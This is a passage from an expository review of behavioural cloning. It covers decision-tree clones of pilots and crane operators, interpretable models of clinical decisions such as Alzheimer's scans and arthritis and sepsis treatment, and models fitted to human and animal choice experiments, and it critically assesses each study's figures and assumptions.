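| More than 4° | Any | Level |
| 4° or less | Zero | Level |
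| 4° or less | Above zero | Strongly up |

Once the aircraft is moving, the rule is to pull back hard on the stick until the nose is more than 4° above the horizon, then level the stick. The autopilot applies each decision after the same delay that the researchers had assumed for the pilot, so the nose keeps rising and usually reaches about 11°. The pilot's own take-offs ended close to that angle, but someone who saw only the tree would think the pilot was aiming for 4°.

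The method of pruning also affects what the tree describes. Maximum likelihood favours branches that help predict the pilot's actions, whereas this procedure keeps a branch only if the tree can't fly the aircraft successfully without it. If the pilot responded to something that made no difference to the take-off, the smallest successful tree would leave out that response.

The trees for the left turn were much more complex. To show how they worked, the researchers pruned them further than they would have for flying. In the simplified version, one tree banks the aircraft to the left, and the other pulls back on the stick when the bank is steep enough. Neither tree refers to the other, but together they produce a coordinated turn. The simplified trees help explain the clone, but they may not be able to fly the aircraft.

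### When the clone flies more smoothly than the pilot

The pruned trees flew very smoothly and avoided many of the small errors the pilots made. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had already noticed this clean-up effect in pole balancing, and Bratko reports that it has occasionally appeared in every task researchers have cloned.

Bain and Sammut attribute the clone's smoothness to pruning, which removes the branches that fit inconsistent actions and corrections for lapses of attention in a pilot's log. Having one action per leaf has a similar effect. If a pilot levels the stick on 80% of visits to a leaf, the clone levels it every time. But some of the smoothness came from the autopilot, which set each control to the average of several recent decisions so that the stick couldn't jump between positions.

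Slips are part of a pilot's behaviour, so a clone without them is a poor guide to how often the pilot will, for example, overshoot a turn. An instructor who wants to teach the pilot's method might prefer the cleaner clone, as long as the missing actions really were slips, but a good flight by the clone can't establish that they were.

Bratko found a successful clone whose method differed from its teacher's. One of the two students who had failed to write a program later applied a learning program to two of his own runs at pole balancing. The program produced a small tree with a formula in each leaf, and this clone balanced the pole well. But the student usually pushed in the same direction for five to eight time steps, and the clone changed direction about five times as often. The clone's movements looked more like the control-theory formula's than the student's. Comparing how often the two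 changed direction was enough to reveal the difference, without knowing the student's true policy.

Bratko then replaced the numbers with features that a person might notice: whether each variable was positive, negative or zero, and the direction of the last push. The new tree describes a simple strategy, which is to keep pushing the cart left while the pole is rotating left and, when the pole starts to swing back, to continue until it is nearly upright. The rule for the right is the mirror image. A controller based on this strategy moved the cart much as the student had.

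That resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bratko supplied part of it. The tree doesn't specify exactly when to change direction, so Bratko chose the angles at which it would by comparing the clone's movements with the student's. The tree also leaves out the cart's position and speed, even though the task was to bring the cart to the middle, so Bratko had to find rules for that by experiment. The tree first tests which way the last push went, which raises the copycat problem. According to the counts in its leaves, its likelier action matches the student's in 327 of the 400 moments used to fit it, while repeating the last push would match in 311.

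### Large rules and brittle clones

Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, later judged that the early flight rules were neither understandable nor very robust. The landing rules took up 8,542 lines of code, more than the 8,428 recorded events they were fitted to. Bain and Sammut note that counting lines of code overstates the size of the trees, but by a factor of less than two. Even half as many lines would be about one for every two events, so this clone was hardly a shorter description than the record.

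The clones could also fail completely if the starting conditions changed or something disturbed the aircraft. One reason is that calm flights contain few examples of recovery. Once the aircraft is at the right altitude and heading in still air, the pilot has nothing to do, so the record doesn't show how the pilot would correct a drift, and the clone's errors can compound. Sammut reports that Arentz obtained more robust clones in 1994 by recording pilots in simulated turbulence. Such recordings also describe the pilot better, because they cover more of the situations the pilot can respond to.

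Urbančič and Bratko found the same brittleness in 1994 with a simulated container crane. The operator must move a load hanging from a trolley and set it down without swing. Beginners slow the trolley and wait for the swinging to stop. Experienced operators slow the trolley so that the load overtakes it, then speed up to catch up with the load just above the target.

Six volunteers learned the task from a picture of the crane. Another six learned it from a display of six numerical variables and did not know they were controlling a crane. According to Sammut, the two groups did equally well, so a mental picture of the crane gave no apparent advantage. The second group's record contained every variable the operators could see, which is rare in studies of people. But the latest values might not fully explain their actions, since operators may also remember earlier ones.

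Some of the crane clones performed better than their teachers, but the rules did not always match people's intuitions. Šuc and Bratko report that typically well under half of the controllers learned in such studies work at all. Recordings of slow, cautious crane operators were by far the most useful for fitting trees. An analyst who kept only the successful clones would therefore learn more about cautious operators than about the most skilled ones.

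### Separating goals from effects

The early trees mapped situations directly to actions and contained no goals. But a pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft has to climb, and may use either the throttle or the angle of the nose to do so. Bain and Sammut therefore developed GRAIL (Goal-directed Reactive Abduction from Inductive Learning), which learns two sets of rules from the same recordings. The goal rules give the values the pilot seems to be aiming for in each situation, and the effect rules give the control settings that produce a desired change.

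For example, in one set of learned goals, the pilot aims for a nose angle of 10° during most of the climb, 4° when the aircraft passes about 1,920 feet, and 2° when it is almost at 2,000 feet. GRAIL subtracts the current angle from the goal to find how fast the nose should move, then picks the effect rule closest to that rate. An elevator setting of −0.28 raises the nose quickly, −0.19 raises it slowly, and 0 holds it steady. The earlier clone also reached an angle close to 10° in practice, but here the reader can find the goal in the rules.

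GRAIL's rules were also much shorter:

| | Take-off, older method | Take-off, GRAIL | Landing, older method | Landing, GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 221 | 65 | 8,542 | 680 |
| Recorded examples | 1,804 | 1,014 | 8,428 | 3,072 |
| Flights | 30 | 1 | 30 | 5 |

The comparison favours GRAIL, because it learned take-off from one flight and landing from five, while the older trees had to fit 30 flights. Some of the older trees' extra lines may reflect differences between those flights. GRAIL's 680 lines also describe a less complete skill, since its clone made a reasonable approach to the runway but had not matched the older clone's landing. Bain and Sammut expected GRAIL's clone to work better from new starting conditions, but had not yet confirmed this.

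Later researchers also divided the problem. Šuc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, learned the operator's path separately from the system's response to the controls, and reported that this usually worked better than direct cloning. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, learned goals separately from the skill of reaching them, and could reuse the learned manoeuvres on a route that also included new ones.

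### Concepts that shorten a description

A pilot making a steady turn follows an arc of a circle, but the early trees could only compare one recorded variable at a time with a threshold. Bain and Sammut describe how Srinivasan and Camacho gave a learning program two further concepts: a circle through three points and a straight-line relationship. From the aircraft's positions during a turn, the program learned that

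roll angle = 0.043 × radius − 19.442.

A tree with a fixed angle in each leaf would need ten leaves to cover a 20° range to within 1°. It would also need the radius of the turn, which was not among the recorded variables.

A new concept can improve a program's predictions without making the program easier to understand. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* gives an example from chess. A program had to recognise illegal positions of two kings and a rook from the pieces' coordinates. Its decision trees were right 67% of the time, no better than calling every position legal. Adding the differences between pairs of coordinates raised their accuracy to about 98%, but the trees still had 40 to 50 nodes and were hard to follow.

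In Michie's other example, a program learned an 83-node tree for deciding whether White wins a particular endgame. Michie considers this tree useless to people. Shapiro then asked a chess master to name eight intermediate concepts, such as a delay in promoting the pawn, and the program learned a small tree for each. The final version had a short main rule that referred to these smaller trees. It was easier to understand because its parts were ideas chess players already used.

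A clone written in a more readable form can be less robust. Camacho and Brazdil's *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* compares decision trees, regression trees and logical rules as ways of writing cloned controllers. The logical rules were the simplest, but trees built by the program CART were the most robust when conditions changed.

### Rules without exact numbers

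Šuc and Bratko returned to the 1994 crane recordings and studied the fastest operator, whose style had been difficult to clone. They derived an equation for the speed that the trolley should have next:

speed = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050Φ,

where X is the trolley's position, from 0 at the start to 60 at the goal, and Φ is the angle of the rope. With the rope vertical, the desired speed rises from 0.9 to about 2.0 at X = 25, then falls to roughly zero at the goal. The last term changes the trolley's speed along with the angle of the rope, which reduces the swing.

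A controller using this equation, a similar one for rope length, and a learned model of how the crane responds to forces completed the task faster than the operator had. Without the numbers, the equation becomes advice one operator could give another: speed up at first, slow down later, and go faster as the rope's angle increases.

A learner sometimes needs numerical details as well as a general strategy. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes a crane experiment in which six volunteers discussed their strategies after 200 attempts each. One of them then cut their best time from 76 seconds to 57 without changing their general strategy, and attributed the improvement to a single numerical detail from the discussion.

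Šuc and colleagues applied the same approach to pilots who flew a circuit through eight square windows in the sky. From some recordings they obtained two rules for steering. The further left the next window is, the more steeply the aircraft should bank left, and the higher the window is, the more the aircraft should raise its nose. A more experienced pilot's rule for the nose also depended on the flaps.

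To find out how much these rules contribute without exact numbers, Šuc and colleagues generated 50 random numerical versions. Each obeyed the experienced pilot's rules and a few common-sense constraints, such as keeping the wings level when the window is straight ahead. Of the 50 versions, 27 at least partially completed the circuit, meaning they flew through five or more windows, missed the others by less than 100 feet and landed successfully.

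The researchers then gave a harder task to ten clones that had completed the whole circuit. All ten completed at least part of it in turbulence, and eight completed at least part of a changed route with a right turn that no pilot had demonstrated. These clones still depended on a good deal of human help. The researchers chose which variables the rules should explain, and the rule for airspeed applied only to routes like the original.

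The steering rules probably transfer well because they refer to the next window, wherever it is. For the same reason, they would fit almost any competent pilot. Except for the use of flaps, a reader can learn little from them about how one pilot's flying differs from another's, although those differences were the reason for fitting each pilot separately in 1992.

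## Clinical records: describing decisions that cannot be rerun

Researchers can test a clone of a pilot by having it fly a simulator. They cannot let a clone of a clinician treat patients, so they can check it only against a record of past care, and nobody knows the policy that produced that record.

Sometimes the record doesn't contain the actions. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) concerns children connected to a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body, and its data don't include the times of the staff's interventions. The researchers inferred an action whenever a control setting changed by more than a threshold chosen by physicians. A different threshold would produce different demonstrations from the same care.

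### What held-out decisions can test

Because clinical decisions cannot be rerun, the main test of a clone is how well it predicts held-out decisions. Clinical studies usually measure this with the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For a yes-or-no decision such as ordering a scan, AUROC is the probability that the clone assigns a higher chance of a scan to a randomly chosen visit where one was ordered than to a randomly chosen visit where none was. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A clone can rank visits well even if its probabilities are badly wrong, so many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a scan, 0 for none). Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25.

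Neither score can distinguish between two policies that predict equally well. Suppose every patient in a record had a scan at the third visit and none had one earlier. "Scan at the third visit" and "scan after two visits without one" both predict this record perfectly. They give different predictions for a patient who had a scan at the second visit, but the record contains no such patient.

An average score can also hide errors at the moments that matter, as in the brake-light example. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which uses hospital records, points out that most treatment decisions come at stable moments when any reasonable action leads to a similar outcome, while a minority determine whether the patient moves towards or away from shock.

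### Scans for Alzheimer's patients

Hüyük and colleagues applied INTERPOLE, their model of beliefs and decision boundaries, to 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American research study. They removed visits that had no dementia score or followed a long gap, which left 1,626 patients, typically with three visits six months apart. The decision at each visit was whether to order an MRI. The model's belief gives a probability to each of three conditions: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia.

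INTERPOLE predicted held-out decisions about as well as a recurrent clone. Its AUROC was 0.60 against 0.61 and its Brier score 0.17 against 0.18, and both differences are much smaller than the spread between runs. Making the model readable therefore barely affected its predictions. But both models ranked visits only slightly better than chance, and we can't tell from the scores whether the clinicians were unpredictable or both models were poor.

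Hüyük and colleagues then used the fitted model to audit the care. They concluded that 6.5% of patients appeared to have been diagnosed late and that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary. Both figures depend on definitions of "late" and "unnecessary" that are easy to miss.

A diagnosis counts as late if the patient wasn't scanned at a visit where a scan was the more likely action under the model, and a later scan then raised the model's belief in one condition to at least 90%. Timeliness is therefore judged by what clinicians usually did, not by what would have been best for the patient. Ordinary variation will also make some diagnoses look late. If clinicians ordered scans at random for 70% of visits, 42% of patients with three visits would miss a scan at one visit and have one later. Only those whose later scan raised the model's belief to 90% would count as late, but their delays would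 be due to chance rather than anything a clinician could correct. The 90% belief is also the model's estimate, since the record doesn't include how confident anyone was.

A scan counts as uninformative if it barely changed the model's belief and no other result would have changed it much either. "Barely" means at least half a standard deviation less than the average change. Because this threshold is relative, it will always flag some scans. If the changes followed a bell curve, 31% of them would fall below it, even if every scan had changed the model's belief twice as much. The condition about other possible results lowers the count, but the 19% still depends a good deal on where the researchers put the cut-off.

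Both figures also depend on the assumption that clinicians order scans to find out which of the three conditions a patient has. One clinician whom Hüyük and colleagues consulted disputed this, saying that international guidelines recommend MRI to exclude other causes of impairment, such as those that need surgery, and that the example patient's condition had become apparent from the dementia score. A scan that rules out a surgical cause may leave the three beliefs unchanged. The model would then count the scan as uninformative, even though the clinician learned what they wanted to know.

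The breakdown by sex is not reliable enough to interpret because two tables are inconsistent. In one, 7.2% of women and 6.0% of men were diagnosed late, which, given the number of women among the patients, implies equal numbers of late-diagnosed women and men. In the next, 61% of the late-diagnosed patients were men.

A more basic doubt is whether clinicians were deciding at all. *Baseline MRI Predictors of Conversion from MCI to Probable AD* explains that ADNI's main goal is to find out whether repeated MRI and other measures can track the disease. *High pulse pressure is a risk factor for prodromal Alzheimer’s disease*, which uses ADNI data, lists scans at fixed times: at the start, after 3, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, and then yearly until month 60. If a protocol called for a scan, its absence may reflect a missed appointment or a gap in the database, and a "late" scan may be the next one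 on the schedule.

The protocol could create a link between diagnosis and care. *Participant and study partner prediction and identification of cognitive impairment* describes a change in May 2014, after which participants with normal cognition came every two years and those who had progressed to impairment or dementia came annually. *Estimating individual trajectories of structural and cognitive decline in mild cognitive impairment* reports that visit frequencies also differed between phases of the study. An analyst could check how much of the policy is the schedule by giving the clone the study phase and the month of each visit. If those two facts predicted most of the scans, the clone would be a description of a research protocol.

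### Trees with a learned history

Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, describe clinicians with decision trees, which many clinical guidelines already use. Their trees are soft, meaning that each test gives a probability of going right instead of a definite answer. The probability is

σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's and b are fitted numbers, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the weight of the leaf at its end. If a patient goes right with probability 0.8 at the first test and 0.9 at the second, that leaf has a weight of 0.72. Each leaf contains fixed probabilities for the actions. Small changes in the w's change the predictions smoothly, so the same gradual optimisation that trains neural networks can fit the whole tree.

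Training starts with a tree that has a single test. The algorithm then splits one leaf at a time, fits the new part, and keeps the split only if it improves predictions for held-out patients. Afterwards, it refits the whole tree and removes branches that few patients reach.

Each leaf also produces a short list of numbers that become inputs at the patient's next visit. These numbers are a learned summary of the patient's history and serve the same purpose as a recurrent network's hidden state. Each leaf also predicts the next observations, so an analyst can ask what the clinician might have expected to see.

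Pace and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients whose records included ten irrelevant measurements and whose doctor treats anyone with a positive result in the last three tests. Their tree reached an AUROC of 0.99, a recurrent clone 0.98, and INTERPOLE only 0.84. INTERPOLE's policy class probably excluded the doctor's rule, because a belief about whether the patient is ill doesn't include how many visits have passed since a positive test. In the earlier simulation by Hüyük and colleagues, the doctor followed INTERPOLE's equations. Each simulation suits the method of the researchers who designed it, and neither shows which kind of policy real clinicians follow.

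On the real records, Pace and colleagues found the following AUROC values. The antibiotic decisions come from 4,222 intensive-care patients.

| Method | Alzheimer's scans | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Recurrent clone | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 |

INTERPOLE's value of 0.44 is worse than guessing, whereas Hüyük and colleagues had reported 0.60 on nearly the same patients. One of the two fits must have been poor, which is another reason to be cautious about audit figures computed from a single fit.

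The fitted trees make clinical sense. The antibiotic trees split on temperature and white blood cell count, which are known signs of infection. For Alzheimer's patients, the trees recommend further scans while the diagnosis is uncertain and none once dementia is established, much like a published guideline. Pace and colleagues report that INTERPOLE's fitted policy does not show this drop in scanning after diagnosis, and they attribute this to the shape of its decision regions. However, a single straight boundary can separate mild impairment from the other two conditions, so the cause may lie elsewhere in the fit.

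The tree also flagged anomalies, visits where it predicted a scan with 90% certainty but the clinician ordered none. These made up 8.4% of visits, and 6.7% of patients had a later scan that seemed to correct such an omission. The second figure is close to INTERPOLE's 6.5%, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because some of the anomalies are likely to be the tree's own errors. If its confident predictions were accurate, one in ten visits with such a prediction would lack a scan through ordinary variation. For these exceptions to reach 8.4% of all visits, at least 84% of visits would need predictions that confident, and the tree's Brier score would then be no more than about 0.12. The actual score was 0.18, so the tree was probably overconfident.

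### Whether a learned history stays readable

The fitted tree is hard to read because every test combines all the observations with all the history numbers. To simplify it, Pace and colleagues first insert the patient's current history into each test, which turns the history's contribution into a constant, and then keep only the observation with the largest weight.

Suppose a test in the tree calculates −2 + 4 × symptom severity + 2h, where h is a number summarising the patient's history, and sends the patient down the right branch if the total is above zero. The test becomes "severity above 0.25" for a patient with h = 0.5, and "severity above 0.75" for one with h = −0.5. Each patient gets a short, clear tree for today's visit, and a reader can see that the threshold has moved. But h has no clinical label, so the reader can't see which past event moved it. Pace and colleagues concede that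 the history numbers may not be interpretable.

In the version used for most experiments, the problem has a partial solution. The history passed on depends only on which leaf the patient reached, so a tree with eight leaves has eight possible histories. An analyst could print one simplified tree for first visits and one for each history, labelled by the leaf that leads to it. Nine trees are a lot to read, but nothing in them is hidden. The simulated doctor's three-test memory needed a more flexible version, in which each new history also depends on the one before, so the number of possible histories multiplies with every visit.

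Simplifying the tree also makes it less accurate. The share of decisions it predicted correctly fell from 77.6% to 74.7% for the scans and from 79.9% to 75.9% for the antibiotics. For the scans, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.59, which removes a third of the improvement over a tree with no history. The headline scores therefore apply to the full tree, and the readable tree is a slightly different policy.

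Deuschel and colleagues make a similar trade-off in *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023), which they also tested on Alzheimer's scans and antibiotics. At each visit, a neural network uses the patient's history to produce the coefficients of a new linear model, which maps the latest observations to the probability of an action. A reader could learn, for example, that a worse memory score raises the odds of a scan for this patient today, but not how the network arrived at that coefficient.

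A single visit also gives little evidence about whether the coefficient is right. A scan probability of 75% corresponds to log-odds of 1.1. If the patient's score is 1, an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 1 give that figure, but so do an intercept of 1.1 and a slope of 0. The network has to choose between them by treating other patients' histories as similar to this one, and the reader can't inspect how it measures similarity.

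### Which parts of the history to include

Researchers can instead summarise a patient's history by hand, using features that already have names. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on four decisions: scans for 1,605 ADNI patients, drugs for 4,391 people with rheumatoid arthritis, fluids and blood-pressure drugs for 20,932 patients with sepsis, and fluids and sedatives for 7,977 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The table gives AUROC on held-out patients. The first four rows show results for ordinary decision trees with different inputs.

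| Model and inputs | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: current observations | 0.539 | 0.588 | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| Tree: previous action | 0.538 | 0.947 | 0.906 | 0.950 |
| Tree: both | 0.543 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| Tree: both, plus sums over the past | 0.650 | 0.965 | 0.923 | 0.967 |
| Recurrent tree from POETREE | 0.628 | 0.900 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.680 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.965 |

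Given a few summaries of the past, the ordinary tree beat the recurrent tree in all four tasks and came close to the neural network in most. Matsson and colleagues had not simplified the recurrent trees, because doing so drastically reduced their performance, so a version that a person could read would have done even worse. *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, which handles only yes-or-no decisions, did best on the Alzheimer's scans, with 0.687.

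A network that compares each patient with a small set of typical cases also did well, reaching 0.949 for sepsis. Its explanations take the form "this patient resembles that one", so the reader has to work out which resemblance matters.

The sums helped most for the Alzheimer's scans, where they worked much better than averages or maximums. One possible reason is that a sum over past visits grows with the number of visits, which gives the tree a measure of how far into the study a patient is. That would fit a fixed schedule of scans, but also clinicians ordering fewer scans once they have several results. Matsson and colleagues suggest instead that the unexplained variation comes from differences between institutions and practitioners. They note that the published diagnostic guideline uses only variables in the record, so clinicians could have relied on those variables, but this doesn't establish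 that they did.

In the other tasks, the previous action alone predicts the next one very well, which raises the copycat problem again. Here the repetition is partly a real feature of care, since clinicians have little reason to change a treatment that works. But "continue the current treatment" doesn't help a reader who wants to know when clinicians stop it.

Among sepsis patients whose condition was changing fastest, a simple model given only the previous action scored about 10% below the network of typical cases. Among stable patients, it scored about 7% below. The simple model was also weak at the start of treatment, when there are few earlier actions to repeat.

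Matsson and colleagues scored decision trees for arthritis treatment only on visits where the treatment changed. A near-optimal tree needed about 30 leaves. They judge a tree of that size hard to understand as a whole, although the path to any one decision is fairly short.

### Switch or stay

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025), a follow-up study, deals with the repetition directly. It covers 1,565 arthritis patients starting their first advanced drug, with eight types of treatment. An ordinary tree fitted to these decisions first splits patients by what they are already taking. It then has a separate branch for each drug, and the same questions about disease activity recur across the branches.

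The solution is to fit two trees. One gives the probability s that the patient switches treatment. The other, fitted only to visits where a switch happened, gives a probability t(k) for each treatment k. Then

- the probability of staying on the current treatment is 1 − s
- the probability of changing to treatment k is s × t(k) / (1 − t(current)).

The division removes the current treatment from the options and rescales the rest. If a patient on drug A has a 20% chance of switching, and the second tree gives 10% to A, 60% to B and 30% to C, the patient has an 80% chance of staying on A, a 13.3% chance of moving to B and a 6.7% chance of moving to C.

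With a third tree for the first prescription, the model reached an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.920 for a single tree and 0.918 for a recurrent network. The error in the predicted probabilities halved. A readable model therefore need not predict less well. The researchers built into the trees the fact that patients usually stay on a treatment, which the network had to learn from limited data.

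The first tree describes when clinicians switch a patient's treatment, the second describes which treatment they choose, and each can be read separately. A large group of patients has less than a 7% chance of switching at any visit. Switches are common among patients taking no arthritis drug or only a conventional one, and become more likely as disease activity rises. Patients who switch from a conventional drug usually add a TNF inhibitor, which blocks a protein involved in inflammation.

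For sepsis, separate trees did no better than a single tree (AUROC 0.868 against 0.869). Staff adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs continuously, so the decision doesn't divide naturally into whether to change treatment and what to change it to. Splitting a policy helps if the split matches how people make the decision, as separating goals from effects did for the pilots.

*Logic-Logit* (2026) instead describes sepsis treatment with short logical rules, covering 14 treatments and 16 vital signs and laboratory values from intensive-care records. One rule links the drug norepinephrine to a diastolic blood pressure of 59 or less together with a clotting time above 12.6 seconds. The blood pressure condition makes sense because norepinephrine raises blood pressure, but the clotting condition is odd because 12.6 seconds is within the usual normal range. Another rule links vasopressin, which also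 raises blood pressure, to a carbon dioxide level above 41, which is normal too. These thresholds may distinguish sicker patients even if doctors weren't looking for them.

### From a description to a recommendation

Matsson and colleagues also use their description to recommend treatments. The simplest policy they recommend always chooses the treatment that clinicians most often chose for similar patients. A second chooses among the two or three most common treatments, in proportion to how often clinicians used them. A third chooses whichever of those treatments had the best average outcome.

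The simplest form, recommending the most common decision, resembles the clean-up effect in flight. In a group where 7% of patients switch treatment at each visit, the recommendation is never to switch. This loses little if the switches were lapses or matters of taste, but if clinicians had noticed something that isn't in the record, it discards their judgement in the cases that needed it.

The researchers estimate how patients would fare under a new policy by reweighting existing patients. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of the new policy's probability for the recorded treatment divided by the clinicians' probability for it. When the new policy always recommends the clinicians' most common treatment, a patient whose care departs from the recommendations even once gets a weight of zero. If clinicians choose that treatment 40% of the time at each of six steps, only 1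 patient in 244 has care that matches every recommendation, and the estimate uses that patient to represent all 244.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how much a few patients dominate. Four patients with equal weights count as four, but if one has ten times the weight of each of the others, the four count as only 1.6. The table gives averages over 50 splits of the data. For arthritis, the value is 10 minus an index of disease activity. For sepsis, survival counts as 100 and death as −100.

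| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective sample | Sepsis value | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Among the three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome of those three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 2 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

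Choosing sepsis treatments at random has an estimated survival rate of 99%, against the actual 86%, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. Deep Q-learning, a standard way to train a network to maximise reward, also appears to be excellent for sepsis, though not as good as random treatment. The high values for the policies chosen by outcome deserve nearly as much suspicion as the estimate for random treatment.

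The result for the most common arthritis treatment is much better supported. The estimated improvement is 1.8 points in disease activity per visit, based on an effective sample of about 400, and the range of estimates doesn't overlap with the range for the clinicians' own policy. For sepsis, the estimated gain from following the most common treatment is smaller, and the range of estimates includes zero.

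These estimates depend on how well the clone describes the clinicians, because the clone's probabilities appear in the denominator of every weight, and errors in them multiply over a patient's visits. The 2024 comparison found that the product of a model's inverse probabilities grew much faster when the model used only a crude summary of a patient's history than when it used a fuller one. This faster growth makes a few patients more likely to dominate the estimate.

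The estimates also depend on the assumption that the record contains everything that affected both the treatment and its outcome, which Matsson and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. Suppose two arthritis patients have the same recorded disease activity, but one tells the doctor that the pain is getting worse. The doctor changes that patient's drug and leaves the other's alone. The patient who stayed on the common treatment is likely to do better, so the reweighted average will overstate the treatment's benefit. A larger registry with the same variables would narrow the margin of error but would not remove this bias.

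## Choice experiments with people, animals and language models

In a choice experiment, the researcher decides what participants see, records all of it, and asks for hundreds of choices among the same few options. The record omits what participants remember or feel, but it is far more complete than a hospital database.

Researchers often fit a flexible neural network to these choices to estimate how much of the behaviour is predictable, a limit that psychologists call the noise ceiling. They then fit a readable model and compare how well it predicts the choices with how well the network does. If the readable model does much worse, it has left out a systematic pattern in the behaviour.

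The network's score is only a lower limit on how predictable the choices are. A network with more data or extra inputs might predict them better, so a readable model that matches the network may still be incomplete.

### How much apparent noise is structure

In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used networks to check whether people's choices are as random as a standard model implies. Participants played games with two slot machines that paid different amounts on average. The experimenter dictated the first four plays of each game, and the participant then had either one free choice or six. With six choices left, trying the less familiar machine can be worthwhile because the result can guide later choices.

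The standard model gives the probability of choosing machine a as

σ((ΔR + αΔI + B) / η),

where ΔR is how much more machine a has paid on average so far, and ΔI is 1 if a is the less-tried machine, −1 if it is the more-tried one and 0 if they are equal. B is a preference for one side of the screen, and η is the decision noise. The larger η is, the closer the choice comes to a coin toss. On the first free choice, η is larger in long games than in short ones. This could be real randomness, or a pattern that the formula can't express.

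Luo and colleagues trained seven types of network on about 1.27 million choices made by 1,392 people. They measured fit by pseudo-R², the fraction by which a model reduces the loss compared with always predicting the overall choice frequencies. The standard model scored 0.22 and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. The best network had a loss of 0.426 nats per choice, just over a fifth lower than the standard model's 0.543.

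The accuracy figures suggest where that fifth came from.

| Model | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one fit for everybody | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, not told who is choosing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Standard model, one fit per person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks, told who is choosing | 81.9% | 75.9% |

The networks were more accurate than the standard model only when they had information about who was choosing. Fitting the standard model separately to each person uses about 50 games of each length, whereas a network can also learn from similar participants. Some of the networks' advantage may therefore come from steadier estimates of each person's habits rather than a richer rule.

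Long games remained about six percentage points harder to predict than short ones. The gap was present in each participant's first game and persisted when the networks carried information from one game to the next. Despite the paper's title, Luo and colleagues say that this gap doesn't by itself establish true randomness, since nobody recorded where participants looked or how alert they were. The information carried between games also covered only the dictated plays, so a participant's habit of switching sides after their last free choice would still look like chance.

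### Networks small enough to draw

A tiny network can also serve as the readable model. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted recurrent networks to the choices of monkeys, rats and mice that were learning which of two actions was more likely to bring a reward. Networks with one to four units predicted these choices as well as larger networks did, and outperformed more than 30 established models.

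A one-unit network's whole memory is one number, which can be expressed as L, the log-odds of choosing the first action. An analyst can therefore represent the network by plotting how much L changes after each possible outcome against the value L had before. For example, a simple learner might close 30% of the gap between L and a maximum of 2 after each reward for the first action. Its changes would lie on a straight line, with L rising by 1.2 from −2 (a probability of 12%) and by 0.6 from 0 (50%).

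The network fitted to one monkey produced curves instead, which means that the monkey's speed of learning depended on what it already preferred. In a two-unit network, the value of an unrewarded action drifted towards the value of the other action, whereas standard models assume that it fades to zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary learning formula. The new formula can be checked by hand, and it predicted choices better than versions with conventional forgetting and nearly as well as the network.

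They also tested the method on simulated learners with known rules. The networks predicted the learners' choices as well as the true models did, and the best network had as many units as the learner had quantities to track.

Even a network with only one or two memory units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the established models, and it needs 500 to 3,000 choices from each animal to predict better than those models. People in such experiments usually make only 150 to 200 choices, so Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on all the participants, then trained a small one to reproduce the large network's probabilities for a single person. The small network therefore clones the large network rather than the person directly, and some of its patterns may come from other participants. The best networks for people also had 5 to 20 units, which is too many to draw,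 so the researchers summarised them with linear equations.

### Searching for programs

Researchers can also search directly for a short program that predicts the choices, instead of interpreting a network. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues did this in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), using FunSearch, a method that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. For each of three species performing a reward-learning task, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best expert-written models. ROTE, described earlier, also uses a language model to write programs, but it weights candidates instead of evolving them.

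Wang and colleagues used a newer tool of the same kind, AlphaEvolve, to compare people with language models. Their method is behavioural cloning with short Python programs as the policy class. Each program takes both players' latest moves, the payoff and its own memory, and returns probabilities for the player's next move. The researchers fit up to ten adjustable numbers in each program by maximum likelihood. The search starts from a program that gives each move a probability of one third. A language model then proposes changes, and AlphaEvolve scores each new version on how well it predicts and how simple it is.

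The measure of simplicity is Halstead effort. If a program has η₁ distinct operators and η₂ distinct operands, which appear N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

effort = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂).

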